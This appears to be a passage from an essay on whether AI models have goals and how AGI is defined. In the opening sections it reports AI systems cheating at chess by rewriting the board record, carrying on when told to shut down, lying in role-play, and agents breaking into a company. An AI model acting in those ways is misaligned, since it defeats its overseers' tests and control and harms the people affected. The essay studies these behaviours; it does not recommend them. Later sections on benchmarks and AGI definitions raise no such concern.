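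Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky seemed to sign in sentences until Herb Terrace, who led the research, studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been cueing him without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues worry that researchers may be cueing language models in the same way. In many studies, they write, researchers give a model a fictional job and a goal, leave an unethical action as the obvious way to achieve it, and then count the action as scheming.

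They also compare the model to an actor, who can play an autocrat or a gangster convincingly, even while improvising. If his character locks up dissidents on stage, we learn nothing fundamental about what the actor wants and can't predict what he will do outside the theatre. They also object to the lack of harmless comparison cases. If researchers instruct a model both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on, it looks as if it is trying to survive. But a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better, and nobody would find that alarming.

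Summerfield and colleagues argue mainly about evidence, and don't claim that scheming is impossible. Their argument about evidence is convincing, because a model that follows a script's cues hasn't shown what it would do without them. It is weaker as an argument that models have no goals. An actor has wishes of his own, such as to earn a living, which we can contrast with the character's. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that a model has a single identity behind its roles, so they object when researchers describe a model as "pretending", since pretending means keeping one's real beliefs and desires separate from the pretence. But the same doubt applies to the claim that a model is *only* acting. If there is nobody behind the role, there are no real goals to contrast with the acted ones, and any goals there are might belong to the character, much as Cole thinks that understanding in the Chinese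 Room could belong to someone other than Searle.

### Rewards, steadiness and real effects

The first step of the argument describes only part of how developers train current models. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever led to a high score, whether or not any person has written something similar. Summerfield and colleagues mention a study in which language models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this counts as hacking. They also note that agents already set subgoals that nobody asked for, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding task.

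A defender of the argument can answer that reinforcement learning starts with a model that already imitates people, and may only make one of its roles more likely, such as a player who cheats. That could well be true, but if training has strengthened a role because it gets results, and the model then adapts its methods to keep getting them, the role meets most of the working definition of a goal. The argument would then hold only under a stricter definition, such as Searle's.

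Another objection is that it is hard to call a goal a role if a model holds it steadily across many situations. Actors drop their roles when the play ends, and a model can be tested to see whether it does the same. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a scenario in which a model is a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its character's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. After scenarios of this kind, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told "You can stop roleplaying now".

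Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity unless they gave it convincing evidence against it or used prompts designed to break its restrictions. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suggest that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas it treated the spy story as fiction.

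Nobody seems to have run quite this test on goals, but it would be easy to adapt. If a model stops pursuing an outcome as soon as someone tells it that the game is over, "role" is a good description. If it continues through changes of topic, user and setting, calling its behavior a role no longer helps us predict what it will do. Persistence isn't conclusive, though, because a model may just be good at following its original instructions. People who play the same part for years, such as undercover police officers, don't necessarily adopt its aims either.

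An acted goal can also have real effects. An actor who robs a bank on stage takes no money because the bank is scenery, but a language model playing a bank robber can move real money if it has access to a real account. Shanahan and colleagues note that someone tricked into paying money into a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 likewise broke into a real company, whatever was going on inside them. This doesn't show that the goals were real in Searle's sense, since a simulated storm connected to a sprinkler system would drench people and still be a simulation. But calling a goal a role is no reason to expect less harm from it.

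### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

If a model is only playing a character, it should keep its own view of the facts while it speaks the character's lines. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with characters from the past, whose beliefs often differ from modern ones. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin should say that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and the test is whether the model also represents this as true.

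They used two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B, and 15 characters, of which ten were historical figures and five were general types from a particular era. For each character, they had another model write 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. To measure what the models represented as true, they trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. The probe was a logistic model like the two-feature spam filter, but its inputs were the language model's activations. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

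They also tested the model's behaviour in two ways. In one test, they wrote a false claim as if the model had said it, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

The researchers created the characters by describing them in the prompt, giving the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers as examples, or training it on 300 answers in the character's voice. They also used Open Character Training, a more thorough method that further trains the model to prefer the character's answers to its own and to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The table gives the results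 for Llama.

| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims because a model with emergent misalignment has no historical character. That row's truth score covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and its other two figures cover a wider range of claims.

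Prompts and light training were enough to produce a convincing character. With a prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, and after training on 300 answers it did so 98.4% of the time. But its representation of the facts hardly changed. After the light training, the character's false beliefs had an average truth score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for its true ones. When challenged, the model often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character.

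Open Character Training had a larger effect. Llama defended more of the character's false beliefs and became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths. The changes were smaller in Qwen. Emergent misalignment changed the truth scores most, even compared with a character given the same amount of training by the same method. The researchers suggest that a prompt selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

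The truth scores are harder to interpret than the behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is, and the ether is a more plausible falsehood than most. The scores and the behaviour do agree to some extent. The lightly trained models defended about 7% of claims with a low truth score and 27% of those with a high one, although the overall correlation was weak (0.21). The researchers use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and don't claim that the models literally believe anything.

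The experiment supports Shanahan and colleagues' account for characters that come from a prompt. It also shows that a role can go deeper with training, so "it's only a role" may be true of a model early in training but misleading later. The helpful assistant most users talk to is a character developers instilled through extensive training, so it may have more in common with the thoroughly trained characters than with a Darwin character created by a prompt. However, results from two older open models are not enough to infer this.

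The results are also limited to beliefs, and goals are harder to test this way. Researchers can use a probe to compare what the model says about light as Darwin with what it otherwise represents as true. They can compare a character's goal only with a goal the model has outside the role, and whether it has one is part of the disagreement.

### What ChatGPT could be said to want

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. This view, called interpretationism, is closely related to Dennett's intentional stance, and it avoids the search for a separate agent behind the role the system plays.

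Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a reason one might attribute beliefs and desires to language models. They first defend the view that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. But a model can also invent a name for something new, and that name has no meaning to inherit because no human author has used it for that thing. The name's reference would be easy to explain if the model intended it, and an interpretationist can say that it did. Lederman and Mahowald stress that even very simple creatures may have beliefs and desires in the interpretationist sense, and they do not claim that models are conscious.

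Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They argue that a model's output has literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have, so its output is meaningless. If they are right, ChatGPT's output "I want to help you" is neither a true nor a false statement about its goals. But anyone who finds it obvious that ChatGPT's sentences mean something will take the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises.

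In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether a model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for representation under several philosophical theories, but find the evidence on action inconclusive. Dispositions to act matter more for goals, since a model could represent a great deal about the world without having any goals.

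An interpretationist would decide what ChatGPT wants by comparing how well different possible desires explain its behavior. It might want to predict text, to help the user, to win the user's approval, or to play whatever character the conversation calls for. In most conversations these desires all lead to the same polite, useful answer, much as reaching the coin and running to the end of the level led to the same moves in CoinRun.

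A system that wants to help and one that wants approval can behave differently in less ordinary cases. If a user proudly presents a business plan with a serious mistake in it, the first would point out the mistake, while the second might praise the plan. If the user then says that the plan belongs to a competitor, the first should still find the same mistake, but the second would probably be much harsher. Predicting human text doesn't explain either response well in a model that developers have trained to write in ways that ordinary people don't.

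Searle would accept that such tests could reveal a useful pattern, but he would deny that they showed that ChatGPT wants anything. In his view, a computer's apparent intentionality belongs to its programmers and users.

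## General intelligence defined by learning and achieving goals

Machines with general ability, popularly known as "strong AI", are now more often called artificial general intelligence. Mark Gubrud, an American researcher, used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people adopted the term. Around 2002, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel was planning a book called *Real AI*, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his company who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence". The book came out under that title in 2007.

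### Voss on the ability to learn anything

The book chapter *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. Peter Voss, who was building a prototype of a generally intelligent system, cares less about how much a system knows than about whether it can acquire new knowledge and skills and apply them appropriately.

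He requires this learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. Suppose a machine has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If its learning is autonomous, it opens the cupboards and tries the hob without a teacher. If its learning is goal-directed, it attends to the pans and ignores the wallpaper. If its learning is adaptive, it builds on what it already knows when the owner buys a new oven or wants the floor cleaned instead.

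Voss argues that a more general system will be less capable at a particular task, given the same resources. Deep Blue, for example, would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. He also warns that when people select and format a system's data in advance, some of the intelligence is theirs rather than the software's.

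Voss planned to start with roughly animal-level perception and learning and add language later. Language models developed in nearly the opposite order. They also do most of their learning in large batches before release, an approach Voss criticised because systems built this way often can't adapt without retraining. By his standard, a model with fixed weights lacks general intelligence, however much it learned in training.

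His definition doesn't include a way to compare two systems. He describes a continuum from hard-coded responses, through the flexible learning of a dog, to human learning, but ranking a program that learns a hundred board games slowly against one that learns three quickly requires a numerical measure.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this definition into a formula.

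In their framework, an environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a simulated stock market. The agent starts without a description of the environment and has to find out what brings reward. Legg and Hutter scale the rewards so that the total in any environment is at most 1, and define the agent's intelligence as:

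Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce, subject to the limit on reward. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with 5 bits. A's weight is 2⁻² = 0.25 and B's is 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03.

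| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist scores much higher overall than the B specialist, even though it does only half as well in B, but it scores lower than the A specialist. The formula therefore doesn't reward breadth as such. Breadth helps because the full sum contains infinitely many environments, and an agent can earn only part of the total from any one of them.

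Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2n + 2(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but test-setters expect 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

Hutter had already described AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on this measure. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the two-environment example, it would start by treating A as eight times as likely as B. If it then saw something that could not happen in A, it would rule out A and act as if it were in B. AIXI learns, but its decision rule is a fixed formula that a person wrote. So, at least in theory,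 a person could write a very general system instead of training one.

### Two objections to the measure

Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the measure. To prove that a 500-bit program is the shortest one that produces some environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running no matter how long one waits, and there is no general method for determining whether they will eventually produce the right result.

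A definition can still be useful as an ideal to approximate. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness generated random environments from short programs and averaged the rewards that several simple learning agents earned in them. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed another practical version, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes as a test of adaptive performance in automatically generated environments, designed for agents of any level or speed. Sampling makes the calculation possible, but a short random program is unlikely to resemble a hospital or an office, so an employer might not learn much from a good score.

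The other objection is harder to answer. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the choice of reference machine. Suppose a different language has a built-in command for B but none for A, so A now takes 5 bits and B takes 2. The specialist in B then scores 0.25 and the generalist still scores 0.14, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

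By a standard theorem, switching languages changes the complexity of every environment by no more than a fixed number of bits. But that number can be large, and a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter reply that the reference machine should be very simple, so it wouldn't have a special command for B. This excludes the obvious tricks but still leaves many simple machines. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI behave very poorly, and they concluded that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is entirely subjective. The formula is therefore more useful for defining general intelligence precisely than for ranking real systems whose scores are close.

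### Why Chollet measures learning instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a French engineer then at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by results alone, because we can't infer intelligence from skill at a task unless we also know how the system acquired that skill. Developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by supplying huge amounts of practice. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 could use only a small fraction of the game's characters, and it beat world champions after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, while a person can become competent in months.

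Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, each task contributes:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test goes beyond what the system practised. Suppose two players reach the same skill at a new card game, with the same generalisation difficulty, and each starts with 100 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 100 units of experience and the other needs 1,900. Priors and experience total 200 units for the first player and 2,000 for the second, so the first is ten times as efficient, although watching them play would not reveal this.

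If a system only repeats what it practised, the task's difficulty is zero, so a perfect score on memorised questions adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence.

Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. It is also hard to apply to a language model, because the trillions of words in its training data count as priors when it starts a new task and might make its efficiency look very low. But people also start with extensive priors, from evolution and years of childhood. Chollet addressed this by testing systems on problems that require only knowledge nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide.

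Chollet published a set of such problems with the paper. In each one, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained hard to solve for about five years. The winning program in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of handwritten operations and solved only about 20% of the hidden problems.

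Reasoning models later did much better on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize thinks part of the improvement came from training on very similar problems, whether or not developers intended this. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt included neither the colour code nor the name of the test. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar problems, check the solutions automatically and train on them. The model's score then rises without the model having to learn efficiently during the test, which is the problem Chollet identified in 2019.

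### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 original video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out how the game works, infer the aim and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

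The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a model can't rely on learned associations, such as keys opening doors. That association may have led GPT-OSS-20B toward a useless key in its maze. ARC Prize also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some of each game's testers solved it, not that a typical person would solve them all. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

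The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system earns (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a system that finishes the first two as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

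The baseline for each level is the number of actions the median player took, counting only players who completed the level. If there are two middle players, ARC Prize uses the higher action count. The original baseline was stricter and was set by the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize defends counting only actions because it puts people and machines on one scale and penalises blind trial and error. But the score covers only part of what Chollet's 2019 definition requires, because it limits experience within the game and leaves the novelty of the games as the only limit on the model's earlier training.

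### One model, two scores

The leading models could barely play ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. The highest score in the revised paper is 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

ARC Prize had planned its official tests to avoid such differences. The prompt was minimal: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," plus a note that the model's reply would be carried over to the next turn. Early tests had suggested that scores with elaborate harnesses mostly reflected the designers' ingenuity. Researchers at Duke University built one harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without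 it. Voss's warning about human help applies here, because the researchers' strategies worked only on some kinds of game.

OpenAI objected in July that the official tests held its models back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and use compaction, which condenses old material when a conversation gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports overall scores of 7.8% under the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings, a bigger rise than the post's title suggests.

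Chollet partly agreed. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. He said that different companies' settings might make comparisons less equal, but that this was tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs.

ARC Prize therefore ran GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter compacts long conversations and preserves the model's reasoning between turns in a form that outsiders can't read.

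| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Greater reasoning effort made the run cheaper because the model needed fewer actions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Keeping track of earlier events in the game apparently mattered more than thinking hard about each move.

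Constantin also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But her title goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it had similar help with its memory, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's result. The setups may not have been identical, but the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% is very large.

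The Standard harness score is better for comparing models, since the harness treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter score is arguably better for comparing a model with people, because the human players did not have to reconstruct the game from their own notes after every move. Unlike the Duke harness, the Provider Adapter also isn't tailored to particular games, and it worked across a set of games that ARC Prize had not published.

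TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported on 18 November 2026 that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although users reported faults. This would be a major advance if the model used the Standard harness, but an improvement of only a tenth of a point if it used the Provider Adapter.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

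ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's measure, GPT-6 Astra learned the test games very efficiently, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and used them to plan its moves. Some people in the industry took the results as a sign that AGI had arrived.

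According to AGI Society, ARC Prize explicitly cautioned that saturating ARC-AGI-3 should not count as proof of AGI. ARC Prize regards the benchmark as a limited evaluation in closed environments, according to the Japanese site ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The games wait for the player's next move, every rule is discoverable, and completing a level confirms that the player was right. A trainee nurse or a new manager gets much slower and less reliable feedback. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He considers the main unknown to be how robustly Astra can build models of a new environment.

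ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target that requires new tests. A critic could complain that this changes the goal whenever a system reaches it, but the position is consistent, because no finite set of games could prove that a system can acquire *any* skill, whereas one skill that people learn quickly and the system learns slowly would be enough to show that it isn't AGI. The 0.50% in March was therefore stronger evidence against AGI than 99.9% is for it. A definition like this can never be fully confirmed, so at some point people would have to decide that they had looked hard enough for a counterexample.

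### Whether these definitions require learning and goals

| Definition or test | Must the system learn during use? | Must it have goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Voss | Yes, continually | Yes, but people may supply them |
| Legg and Hutter | Not explicitly, but a high score requires responding to experience | It must earn the rewards that each environment gives |
| Chollet (2019) | The system being measured must learn; the skill it produces need not | No, beyond the tasks that it is given |
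| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, within each game | It must work out what counts as winning |

Voss accepts goals that are hard-wired, set by other people or generated by the system itself, so his definition doesn't require a machine to choose its own. Legg and Hutter require even less, because their formula measures only the rewards an agent earns. A table with a row for every possible history of observations would score the same as an agent with goals that took the same actions. The table never changes, but it must still respond differently to different experiences, because nothing specifies in advance which environment it is in.

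Chollet separates the system that learns from the skill it produces. In AlphaZero's case, he would assess the training procedure along with the network, and treat the trained chess player as their product. An intelligent process could therefore produce a player that no longer learns and isn't intelligent in his sense.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing whether a system can find a goal for itself. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists "goal acquisition" among the new abilities the benchmark would require. But the prompt already tells the model to win, so the model only has to work out what winning involves, rather than choose its own goal.

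The games also require only a limited kind of learning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. But a frozen model can do this with notes or preserved reasoning, and can lose those lessons when the game ends. Voss wanted learning to accumulate, so that a system would be better at its hundredth game because it had played the first ninety-nine.

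## General intelligence defined by comparison with people

Company executives and journalists usually use "AGI" to mean a machine that is as good as people, and seldom have Legg and Hutter's formula or Chollet's learning efficiency in mind. Comparing machines with people avoids the need to define intelligence in the abstract, but a tester still has to choose the people and the tasks. For example, a system might draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers.

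OpenAI compares machines with people at paid work. Google DeepMind compares them on a wide range of tasks and at several levels of skill. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors compare them on the mental abilities that psychologists test.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing whether a system meets this definition would require a list of the work people do for money, a value for each kind of work, and a fair comparison between the system and the people who do that work now.

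The result depends on how the tester measures value. Suppose office workers make up 40% of the workforce and earn 60% of all wages, and a system outperforms all of them but can't do physical work. The system outperforms people at most work if the tester measures work by wages rather than by number of workers.

The list would also change as machines improve. If software makes translation almost free, customers will spend less on it, and it will make up a smaller share of economically valuable work. A system that replaced human translators could therefore move further from AGI by this definition.

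The charter's definition does not exclude physical work. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI originally meant a computer that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Most of the field moved to narrower definitions when robotics fell behind the rest of computing.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the charter's wording contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The wording apparently covers a childminder's work but not a parent's, for example. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and others, points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn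 billions. This is a better objection to measuring AGI by profit than to the charter, because a phone doesn't outperform people at most jobs.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used profit as a measure of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years, their agreement included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

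The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would be hard to apply in a contract dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check this more easily than the charter's definition, but a company could meet it with a few very profitable narrow products.

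In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft would therefore have lost less from a verdict than under the original clause, but it would still have lost its share of revenue. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

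The clause now appears to have no effect. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. Willison infers from the wording about progress that the clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. The announcement doesn't mention AGI and none of its terms depend on it, though the companies have not published the full contract.

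### Google DeepMind's levels

The grid that classes AlphaGo as narrow and the language models of about 2024 as "emerging" AGI comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It treats performance, generality and autonomy as separate matters. Performance means how well a system does a task compared with people, and it has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance needed |
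|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing in Welsh, these would be adults who can write Welsh. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks add to a system's generality, but Lassiter and Bent do not require them. They rate systems only on what they can do, so a handwritten program would get the same rating as a learned model with the same capabilities.

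Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system matches 95% of skilled adults on four of them, 60% on two and 20% on the other four. It reaches the Competent standard on six tasks and the Expert standard on four. The system is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but only Emerging if it means at least eight out of ten.

Whether a system counts as general depends on the level of performance required. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the DeepMind definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A system that is general under a low threshold can therefore be narrow under a higher one.

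Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that acts by itself. In its summary of the paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that higher levels of AGI make new uses possible, including fully autonomous ones, but don't determine which use people choose. For instance, a hospital could use an Expert system only as an adviser.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees of generality instead. A more practical problem is that the levels have no accompanying test. Morris and colleagues discuss the need for a benchmark with realistic tasks that researchers would keep updating, but they do not supply one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, says that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons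 with human performance. It proposes starting from a list of human mental abilities, as Hendrycks and his co-authors had already done.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to have at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and to be at least as good at them. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

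| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has smaller parts with their own tests. Common sense is worth 2 points, and a model needs to score over 85% on questions about everyday physics and over 80% on questions about everyday morality, without using a search engine. Adaptation is worth 1 point, and testers can measure it with a card-sorting task in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 did not get this point, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover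 the rules of unfamiliar games, suggest that it might get the point.

The low mark for long-term memory storage affects the verdict most. The test questions include "Please recall the address I mentioned earlier today", and both models scored zero, as expected of models that don't learn after training. Hendrycks and his co-authors call long prompts and search tools "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover up a weakness. A developer can paste a whole codebase into a prompt, but this is expensive and doesn't work for a job that builds up weeks of context.

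A chatbot that saves notes between conversations could still recall the address. If a tester counts saved notes as memory, a product could score some of these points even though the model inside it could not. The result then depends partly on whether the tester is assessing the model or the whole system.

The equal weights are easy to criticise, and the paper accepts that others would be reasonable. The choice of weights affects how far away AGI looks. With double weight on memory storage, GPT-5 would score 57 out of 110, or 52%, and without memory storage it would score 57 out of 90, or 63%. But the weights don't affect whether a system is AGI, because that requires a score of 100%, which means full marks on every ability included. The paper also warns that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends reporting the whole profile of scores.

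A full score may be a higher standard than the definition suggests. In the paper, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, not just someone with a degree. The tests include judging music and keeping a rhythm, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

### The argument that language models are already general

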